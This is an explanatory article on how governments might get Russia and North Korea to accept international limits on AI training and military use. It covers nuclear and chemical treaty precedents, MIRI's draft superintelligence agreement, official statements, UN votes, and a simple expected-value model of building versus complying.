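# Incentives for holdout states such as Russia and North Korea to respect international limits on AI

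## Holdout states and the AI limits they might join

An international limit on AI is a restriction that governments agree to place on developing or using artificial intelligence. Such limits could include a cap on the computation used to train a model, or a rule that a human must approve every airstrike. The most demanding proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Their supporters mostly fear a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers or public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

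If a superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it, one capable state that keeps developing AI could defeat such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives rough estimates of how long a partial pause would hold. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both estimates concern catching up with the leading developers of 2025, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far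 beyond that level superintelligence lies. They also don't name the next closest developer, which might be a European company rather than a laboratory in Russia or North Korea. The danger posed by a state's refusal to join therefore also depends on what that state could build.

### Three ways of holding out

A holdout state is one that refuses to join an agreement, breaks it while a member, or leaves it. Between them, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have had all three kinds.

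- A non-party has not joined the treaty and has no legal duties under it. India never signed the NPT, and it tested nuclear explosives in 1974 and 1998.
- A party can join and cheat. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and undertook to give up its chemical weapons. Investigators from the convention's own organisation later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017.
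- A party can withdraw. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

These situations pose different problems for a coalition, meaning the states that have joined a limit and are trying to extend it to others. A non-party has broken no promise. Other governments could deplore India's tests, but they could not call them a breach of a treaty that India had refused to sign. A party that cheats has made a commitment and accepted at least some inspections, so the others have a legal complaint if they can catch it. A state that withdraws may keep equipment and knowledge that it acquired as a member. One government can be in more than one of these positions over time. North Korea was already in dispute with inspectors over its plutonium in the early 1990s, a decade before it left.

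A government can also refrain from building something without signing an agreement that forbids it. Joining an agreement means taking on legal duties, and complying means carrying them out, which usually involves declarations and inspections as well as abstaining from the forbidden activity. Not building means only that the state does not make the forbidden thing, whatever its reasons. South Sudan, for example, belongs to neither the NPT nor the CWC, but few people worry that it will build a nuclear weapon.

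If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, what matters most is that no state builds it, and a state with few AI chips may not build it even if nobody persuades it to hold back. But other states have to be able to tell. Scher and colleagues expect every member of an agreement to want assurance that nobody is running a secret project, and a non-party that admits no inspectors will struggle to give that assurance even when it is telling the truth. An incentive may therefore work on one of these levels and fail on another. An embargo on chips could stop a state from building superintelligence without making it join an agreement, while an offer of trade could win a signature without changing what happens in a hidden data centre.

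### What the nuclear and chemical treaties require

The NPT, in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. Russia has since taken the Soviet Union's place. These states must not pass their weapons on, and they undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, but they keep a right to civilian nuclear technology. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and each state settles the details with the agency separately. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence and gives the NPT's membership as 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and acquired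 nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge having them. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea invoked this clause, but the other members have never settled whether its withdrawal was valid, and the figure of 191 still includes it.

The CWC binds every member to the same rules. Each undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must declare and destroy any that it holds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the destruction and inspects sites in the civilian chemical industry. A member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The convention entered into force in 1997, and *If Anyone Builds It* puts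 its membership at 193. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it. Israel signed but did not ratify, so it is not a party.

Russia and North Korea therefore approach AI with very different treaty commitments. Russia belongs to both treaties and has a special status under the NPT, while North Korea considers itself outside both.

Most observers count the NPT as a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been. If Anyone Builds It accepts that view but argues that the precedent offers little comfort for AI. Four states acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and the world has lived with the result. If a single superintelligence were as dangerous as a large nuclear war, as the draft holds, an AI limit with four such exceptions would have failed. A government that does not share this view has no reason to hold an AI limit to such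 a strict standard, and could reasonably settle for slowing the technology's spread.

### What governments have agreed about AI so far

Limits on AI can apply to development, such as a cap on training that restricts how capable a system anyone may build, or to military use, restricting what armed forces may let AI do. A state may accept one and reject the other. A government might readily promise that humans will control its nuclear launches, since its leaders want to keep that power anyway, but refuse a training cap that would freeze it behind its rivals. A country far from the technical frontier gives up little by accepting a cap on very large models, but it may reject limits on military use if it depends heavily on cheap autonomous drones. Limits on military use are also much harder to verify. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, whereas a human's approval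 of a strike leaves hardly any trace that a foreign inspector could examine.

As of December 2026, no binding international cap on AI capability exists. Existing arrangements are mostly talks and informal understandings between the United States and China. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua, China's official news agency, announced this in *Urgent* (2026). The White House's own announcement, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), refers to "super intelligence". This is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so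 it does not mean that the two countries are negotiating specifically about superhuman systems. The White House did not define an incident. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

An incident channel can prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't restrict what anyone builds. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped the next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, in November, would go somewhat further. He expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on his speech of 10 November.

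Two understandings came out of Shenzhen, both known mainly from American officials' television interviews. President Donald Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The scope of that agreement is uncertain, because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring to "any military decisions" at one point and "major" military actions at another. Those two rules would be very different for an army that lets software choose targets for small drones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military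 AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a joint "peace declaration". They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, mention no AI terms in the declaration and report Putin's remark that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The AI understandings are still only between Washington and Beijing.

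Wider efforts have produced less. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common risk threshold, and neither the United States nor China signed, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a nonbinding appeal to governments to work out a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Al Jazeera covered the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

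The United States could turn out to be the most important holdout. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the "bad elements" of AI need careful management, and then that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which would leave more room for rules at home. That version fits what White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in September, quoted by Stan, that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In either version, Trump's position is hard to reconcile with a binding international cap.

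Xi sounded more favourable to safety rules than Trump and called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). At the same gathering, IANS reported, he also urged governments to spread AI through their industries, and keeping AI under human control does not rule out making it much more powerful. Any discussion of Russia and North Korea as holdouts therefore assumes that the two leading powers, the United States and China, have first bound themselves, which they have not done.

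### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 gives the most detailed picture of what such a step might look like. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist, and warn that progress in AI could make it less effective than it would have been at the time of writing. The draft is useful for studying holdouts because it spells out what a state would be agreeing to or refusing.

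Under the proposal, any other country would be joining a system run by the United States and China. These two would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would decide by unanimous consent and could later admit other states with significant power or with leverage over AI development. The council would be small so that its members could change the rules quickly. Under it, the staff of a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to technical definitions.

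The draft's core restriction is on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Members may freely train models with fewer than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report the code, data and expected computation, obtain approval, and let the technical body monitor the run and pause it if something looks alarming. They may not train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter guide to the draft's fifteen articles, adds a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training after a model's main training run.

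These numbers are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous system. Better algorithms also keep increasing the capability that a given amount of computation can produce. Members could continue using existing AI. But a country without a strong model of its own would be agreeing to stay behind, which is a different sacrifice from the one the leading countries would make.

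Governments cannot observe training directly, so the draft controls hardware. Members must move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, into facilities that the technical body monitors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This exemption fits the training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP fairly well. *If Anyone Builds It* rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so sixteen running at half that speed would take about four years to reach the ceiling and about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where reporting begins. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is manageable as long as a handful of firms dominate production. Because better algorithms could make small clusters dangerous, members would restrict research into more efficient training methods and monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers.

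The draft has provisions for every kind of holdout. Members need not enforce the ban on non-parties themselves, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. These measures range from trade restrictions and sanctions to, as a last resort, cyber and military operations against a facility. A member suspected of cheating has five days to answer an inquiry and may face a challenge inspection modeled on the CWC's. If the council confirms a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, as MIRI explains, and during that year the council may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. The NPT requires only three months' notice and does not oblige a departing state to give anything back. The draft's withdrawal rules formally close the route that North Korea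 took, but a government determined to leave could stop cooperating on the first day, and the coalition would then be dealing with a violator instead of a withdrawing state.

Scher and colleagues expect few countries to end up in that position. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states through the two powers' influence and a growing understanding of the risks. They propose adding benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions where those fall short. The nuclear record gives some reason for doubt. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the NPT from the beginning, when they dominated world politics, and a few determined governments still built nuclear weapons. MIRI also leaves persuading holdouts to the last stage of its suggested path, after the two powers have exchanged information, tested verification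 methods and agreed on their own limits. The September incident channel resembles an early step on that path.

If Anyone Builds It proposes nearly the same training limits but distributes power differently. Its draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have reserved seats, so Russia would help govern the agreement from the start. Under MIRI's plan, Russia would have to wait for the United States and China to admit it. The draft is also harsher on non-parties than MIRI's plan, since it would deny them any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if used without supervision. North Korea would therefore have no lawful access to a large AI cluster if it stayed out. It could join and have one vote in the agency's annual conference.

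## What Russia and North Korea want from AI and say about limits

No government has yet asked Russia or North Korea to accept a cap on AI training, so neither has had to answer. Anyone predicting their answers has to rely on speeches, United Nations votes and the AI systems each country is building. Russian officials have said a great deal about AI, often contradicting each other. North Korea's leaders have said much less, mostly about weapons.

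### Russia's models and computers

Russia trains its own large language models but has a small share of the world's computing power. In July 2026 deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov complained that the United States and China together held 90% of AI capacity, according to RT's *Алимов назвал настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей в двух странах* (2026). If that figure is roughly right, Russia shares the remaining 10% with Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and all other countries, which suggests its own share is a few percent at most.

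More exact estimates are hard to find. Chervonenkis, the largest Russian machine in the international supercomputer rankings, belongs to the internet company Yandex. It dates from 2021 and contains about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. At 40% of their top speed, these chips would take about two months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the training ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. Russia may well have larger clusters by now, but Western export controls give their owners a reason to keep quiet about them.

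Yandex's main domestic rival in AI is Sber, a state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models. In November 2025 Sber released a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, about 36 billion of which are active at any one time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so this model would have crossed MIRI's ceiling after about 4.6 trillion tokens. Developers usually train models of that size on more, so Sber has probably already built a model that the MIRI draft would forbid. The model was still far from the frontier, since the largest American training runs had passed 10²⁶ operations by then. Russian developers also build on foreign models, and Yandex has started at least one of its own from the published weights of Qwen, a Chinese model.

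President Vladimir Putin said at Sber's AI conference on 26 November that he wants AI used throughout the economy and run on independent Russian digital infrastructure, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). (Sputnik and RT are Russian state media, so they are good evidence of what officials said but of little else.) He ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants to supply that infrastructure. He insisted that Russia must set the safety and behaviour requirements for its own models, and warned against a situation where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He also raised a cultural worry, that a model trained on foreign values imperceptibly passes them on to millions of users.

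Putin was less enthusiastic about the race to build the most advanced models. He said that their cost keeps rising, that commercial success is far from guaranteed, and that the banks financing giant computing centres are taking a risk. He added that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority. Russia cannot match American spending, so Putin has an obvious motive for playing down what the money buys. Still, the speech fits Russia's record of building capable domestic models some way behind the leaders, and Putin seems to care more about independence than about being first.

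### What Russian officials say about limits

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the most alarmed statement of the autumn. Kuznetsov (2026), in *Медведев заявил, что миру нужно надеяться на милость ИИ*, a report for the state broadcaster Vesti, quotes his 14 September post. Medvedev wrote that an AI managing a factory or a transport hub could do colossal damage, for instance by making aircraft collide or destroying a nuclear power station. He saw common principles of regulation as the obvious response, since they would give everyone at least some chance of controlling AI's development. But he thought corporate greed and insatiable human passions would prevent countries from agreeing on them. He concluded that people could only count on the mercy of the victor, a future superintelligence that might take pity on its parents.

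News outlets drew different conclusions from the message. Vedomosti's *Медведев назвал реальными риски ИИ и предупредил о возможных катастрофах* (2026) led with his view that fears about AI's rapid development are real. The radio station Govorit Moskva's *Дмитрий Медведев назвал туманной перспективу гибели человечества от ИИ* led with his doubts about human extinction, which he considered a hazy prospect. He also accused AI developers of being disingenuous when they claim to fear for humanity. Both summaries are fair, because Medvedev takes large accidents seriously but does not appear to share the belief that motivates MIRI's proposal. His posts are often sardonic and provocative, and he does not set Russian policy, so his wording is weak evidence of Russia's position. His claim that corporate greed prevents an agreement could still be tested. If the United States and China had already restrained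 their own companies, greed would no longer explain why an agreement was impossible.

A day earlier, Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund and Putin's envoy for foreign investment, had dismissed industry leaders' calls to slow AI down. "You can't put the genie back in the bottle" is the only argument that RT's *Дмитриев назвал невозможным замедление развития ИИ* (2026) quotes from him.

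Putin sounded more welcoming on 1 October, at the annual meeting of the Valdai discussion club. He said it would be very good to work out rules in good time for using AI in the interests of all humanity (RT, *Путин*, 2026). His emphasis had shifted by the Sber conference eight weeks later. Sputnik reported that he noted a serious increase in AI incidents worldwide and wanted effective protection for the state and its critical infrastructure. But he opposed "excessive prohibitions" and said attempts to block technologies obviously could not succeed.

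Some of these contradictions disappear if we separate rules for using AI from limits on developing it. Putin's remark at Valdai was about use. Dmitriev and Putin agree that trying to stop development is futile, while Medvedev thinks an agreement would help if anyone could reach one. None of the three rejected a specific cap or said what Russia would do if Washington and Beijing adopted one. Their pessimism could be a firm position or a comment on the current state of diplomacy.

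Alimov has been more consistent, and his objections are more relevant to how a coalition might treat Russia. In July he argued that it is extremely difficult to talk about building an equal and comprehensive system of international cooperation when two countries have 90% of AI capacity. In October he attacked the Trump administration's decision to rename AI "super intelligence". Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes him as calling it a departure from the principle that humans should keep control over significant decisions. He linked the new name to an American drive for dominance, which he said was concentrating technology in a few states and corporations and making "illegitimate unilateral sanctions" routine.

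The agreement MIRI proposes, run by the United States and China, would look to Alimov like the same concentration of power, formalized by a treaty. His complaints also suggest what Russia might ask for in return for joining, such as a seat on the governing body or relief from technology sanctions. His support for human control may not extend to the Russian army.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

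The best evidence of how Russia responds when other governments propose restrictions comes from talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose five protocols restrict or ban arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. The treaty's 128 parties, including Russia, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

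In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving its legal form open. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft from session to session. By September 2025, 42 countries had said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

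The group's last session ran from 31 August to early September 2026 and ended with a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. The Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 countries had agreed to it (Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). That agreement required concessions. *The Washington Post* reported later that month that Russia and the United States had effectively blocked preparations for a binding treaty and secured the removal of several provisions on human control over AI's decisions (summarised in Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026)). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text understated the progress made but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations.

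Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defended the deletions in an interview with Lenta.ru. He said Russia and the United States were correcting the draft by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law, which some experts had blurred with human rights and ethical principles. Everyone values human dignity, he said, but he questioned how it could be converted into specific treaty provisions. In a second interview, Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта неожиданная схожесть позиций России и США в военном ИИ* (2026), he argued that the law already holds individuals responsible for war crimes, including those committed with AI. This is a serious legal position that Washington largely shares. It is also convenient for an army that wants no new restrictions, and it leaves out the problem that prompted the talks, which is that courts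 punish people for what they intended or should have foreseen, and this may be hard to establish when software picked the target.

A review conference from 16 to 20 November had to decide whether to negotiate. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what delegates said in the corridors.

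Russia began by blocking the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted on having no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions through Friday night. They downgraded the protocol to an "instrument", then accepted that it would contain both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

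States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that it might fall short. Activists blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel as an opponent.

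Putin had joined the Shenzhen peace declaration the day before that last night of bargaining. Russia will endorse general statements while its diplomats argue over a single verb in a text that might one day constrain its army.

Russia's position in Geneva is a poor guide to how it would respond to a training cap. Russia is fighting a war in which drones are central, and in the summer its defence minister promised results from AI in air defence by November, according to RT. A ban on some autonomous weapons would affect operations now under way, whereas a cap on very large models would not. Refusing was also much easier in Geneva because the United States refused too. Under an AI limit led by Washington and Beijing, Russia would have to refuse alone or nearly alone.

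A seat on MIRI's Executive Council would answer Alimov's complaint about exclusion, but because the council needs unanimity, the seat would also let Moscow block decisions as it did in the Geneva talks. The draft in If Anyone Builds It uses majority voting, so a Russian seat would be less risky for the other members.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopts non-binding resolutions by majority vote, so a few opposing states cannot block them. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6. Both mainly called for further consultations.

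| State | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against |
| United States | For | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |

Support among other countries has held steady. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, records a similar majority for a more recent text. The main change between the two votes in the table is that the United States moved to Russia's side. North Korea's shift matters less in practice because it is not a party to the weapons convention, so even a binding protocol agreed in Geneva would not apply to it.

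In 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Russia, North Korea and the United States voted against it. A vote against the resolution does not prove that a government intends to automate its arsenal, since the United States has promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and still opposed the text. Nuclear powers tend to resist any resolution in which other states tell them how to run their forces.

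Russia wants the world to adopt its own draft on AI governance. The UN General Assembly's economic committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57 on 24 or 25 November 2026, depending on the time zone. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47, citing the UN's announcement. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

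The draft supports the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). One of the draft's 13 points requires respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Kozyulin wanted this kind of language out of the Geneva text, but unlike that text, the Russian draft excludes military AI. Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told reporters that the draft's supporters want to build their digital future "without the dictates of a number of countries and corporations", and that Western states had tried to obstruct the draft. The United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes.

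None of this would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. The vote does show that Moscow is willing to support international AI institutions when they are part of the UN, give the leading AI powers no special status and do not cover weapons. A training cap could in principle meet all of these conditions. Verifying the cap without inspecting military data centres would be much harder, because a cluster that trains a civilian model can train a military one just as well.

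### North Korea's drones and hackers

Co-sponsoring the Russian draft is one of the few positions that North Korea has taken on civilian AI governance, but its leader, Kim Jong Un, has spoken directly about military AI. At a weapons exhibition in late October 2026, Kim called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology and said that putting high-level AI into unmanned weapons should be a top priority. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) cites KCNA, the state news agency, for these remarks. Kim had already ordered the mass production of suicide attack drones in November 2024 and watched tests of versions equipped with AI in March 2025. That September he described AI as a top priority in modernising the country's weapons.

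Analysts who studied photographs of the exhibition saw racks of small attack drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. They took this as a sign that North Korea wants cheap weapons in large numbers, perhaps because of what its soldiers have learned in Ukraine. South Korean intelligence believes that more than 16,000 North Korean personnel have gone to Russia since October 2024. Some mock targets resembled South Korean howitzers and American-type tanks.

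KCNA has strong reasons to exaggerate, and a photograph of a drone hitting a vehicle cannot show whether software or a human operator chose the target. But the goal is technically modest, since training a standard model to recognise vehicles in images takes less than a hundredth of the 10²² operations at which MIRI's draft would first require a state to report anything. North Korea could build a large arsenal of drones that find their own targets without coming near a limit on training.

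Much less is known about North Korea's other AI work. Its scientists have published machine-learning research on subjects including nuclear reactor safety, Covid-19 and simulated battles, in some cases with co-authors in China. Outsiders have not been able to test any North Korean large language model, and there is no reliable public count of the country's AI chips. UN sanctions forbid it to import most electrical equipment, but because of smuggling it may have more than the sanctions allow. On present evidence, it is very unlikely to be among the next developers of frontier AI.

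North Korean hackers and undercover workers already use AI built by others. In August 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude model to get remote jobs at large American companies under false identities, and then to do the work. Their wages helped fund the government. Theft brings in far more. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in 2025, roughly $1.5 billion of it in a single attack on the exchange Bybit. It is unclear how much AI contributed to those thefts, since the same hackers were already carrying out thefts worth hundreds of millions of dollars each before capable language models were widely available. The benefit to fake job applicants is easier to see, because a model can write fluent English and working code for someone who struggles with both.

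### Which limits would cost them little

A ceiling on training would barely constrain North Korea at present, because it is not known to train anything that a ceiling would stop. It could more easily promise not to build superintelligence than let anyone check. The government keeps foreigners away from most of its territory, and inspectors looking for hidden data centres might see other things it wants to hide. A limit on autonomous weapons would restrict a programme that Kim personally promotes. Rules that oblige AI companies to verify who their customers are would make work harder for North Korea's hackers and fake job applicants. Those rules don't require North Korea's consent, however, since the companies and their home governments would apply them.

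How a limit would affect Russia depends largely on where it is set. At 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's figure, Russian developers could continue everything they are known to be doing, while their American competitors would have to stop. Putin's doubts about the economics of giant models suggest that he could present such a limit as common sense. But Russia would give up the chance to catch up later, and the leading countries would keep the more powerful models they already have.

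MIRI's actual ceiling would probably prevent Sber from training a successor to its largest GigaChat model, leaving Russia more dependent on foreign models that Putin regards as carriers of foreign values. The draft's monitoring rules could be even harder for Russia to accept. Chervonenkis alone is equivalent to about 500 H100s, far above the draft's monitoring threshold of 16. A foreign-run body would also have the power to pause training, which is close to the button that Putin warned about.

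Sharing information about AI accidents would be easier for both governments, as long as each could decide what counts as an accident and leave out its armed forces. Those terms would require little of either government, and Russia might even welcome the exchange, given how often its officials talk about incidents.

A promise that humans will control nuclear launches also seems to require little of Russia and North Korea, at least while Putin and Kim are alive to give the orders. It is harder to make that promise for launches after their deaths. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate even if an attack had destroyed its leadership, and Russia is believed to maintain it. Duty officers reportedly still play a part. A North Korean law of 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system.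 It is unclear whether surviving officers or a machine would carry this out. Both governments could probably sign a general statement about human control, but they would scrutinize any wording that covered these arrangements.

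## How a government weighs building against holding back

Suppose the United States and China have bound themselves to a training cap, and a third government must decide whether to join them or to stay out and try to build superintelligence. A short formula helps to show what each incentive would change. Staying out and building beats joining and complying when

p[cG − (1 − c)L] > dS + B

The left side is what the government expects to get from the project, and the right side is the price it pays.

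| Symbol | Meaning | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of building the system before someone stops the project | Denial of chips, sabotage, attack |
| c | Chance of keeping control of the system | Safety research, evidence of danger |
| G | Gain if control holds | Security guarantees, which make an edge over rivals less necessary |
| L | Loss if control fails | Beliefs about how bad the outcome would be |
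| d | Chance that others detect the project | Inspections, intelligence |
| S | Penalty after detection | Sanctions, military threats, damage to reputation |
| B | Membership benefits forgone | Trade, technology, a say in decisions |

If safety research raises c, it makes any given project less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it also makes building more attractive.

### Working the numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 100 and L is 1,000, so that losing control is ten times as bad as success is good. If the government faces no penalty and has no benefits to forgo, it builds whenever 100c exceeds 1,000(1 − c), which means it tolerates up to a 9.1% risk of losing control. The chance of success, p, doesn't affect this result, because a failed attempt leaves the government no worse off than not trying.

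Now suppose dS + B is 5 and the chance of success is 10%. The expression in square brackets must then exceed 50, so the government tolerates a risk of only 4.5%. If its chance of success is 1%, the expression must exceed 500. Even a perfectly safe system is worth only 100, so this government never builds.

The same penalty would hardly affect a front-runner. A state with an 80% chance of success would tolerate a risk of 8.5% instead of 9.1%. Denial and penalties therefore work best together, and on weak states. The formula also leaves out the cost of chips, electricity and staff, which belongs on the right side and would discourage a weak state further.

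A government may also believe that others will cause the catastrophe whatever it does. If they would do so half the time, its own choice accounts for a loss of only 500, and it tolerates a risk of 16.7% if building has no other downside. This assumes that the government still gets its full gain when others cause the disaster. If the disaster wipes out the gain too, the government's choice matters only in the other half of cases, where the full gain and the full loss are both at stake, and the risk it tolerates returns to 9.1%. So "somebody will do it anyway" is a good reason to build only if the government expects to profit before the disaster. The argument also weakens if the leading powers have really stopped.

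### Why a member might cheat

A state that joins and builds in secret collects the benefits of membership until someone catches it. Its expected loss is d(S + B), compared with dS + B for a state that builds outside the agreement. If the penalty S is 4, the benefits B are 3 and the chance of detection d is 50%, the expected loss is 3.5 for cheating inside the agreement and 5, as before, for building outside it. With a 10% chance of success, the state that cheats would accept up to a 5.9% risk of losing control, compared with 4.5% for the state outside.

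The next table compares all four options, counting staying out and not building as zero.

| Option | Risk of losing control: 3% | 5% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, don't build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Join and comply | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay out and build | 4.7 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| Join and build secretly | 6.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

At a risk of 5%, the benefits are large enough to get the government to join the agreement, but too small to make it comply unless the coalition has a detection rate of about 64%. In practice, a government that joins and cheats would face different odds from one that stays out. It has to hide its project from inspectors, which raises d, and a project small enough to hide probably has a lower p.

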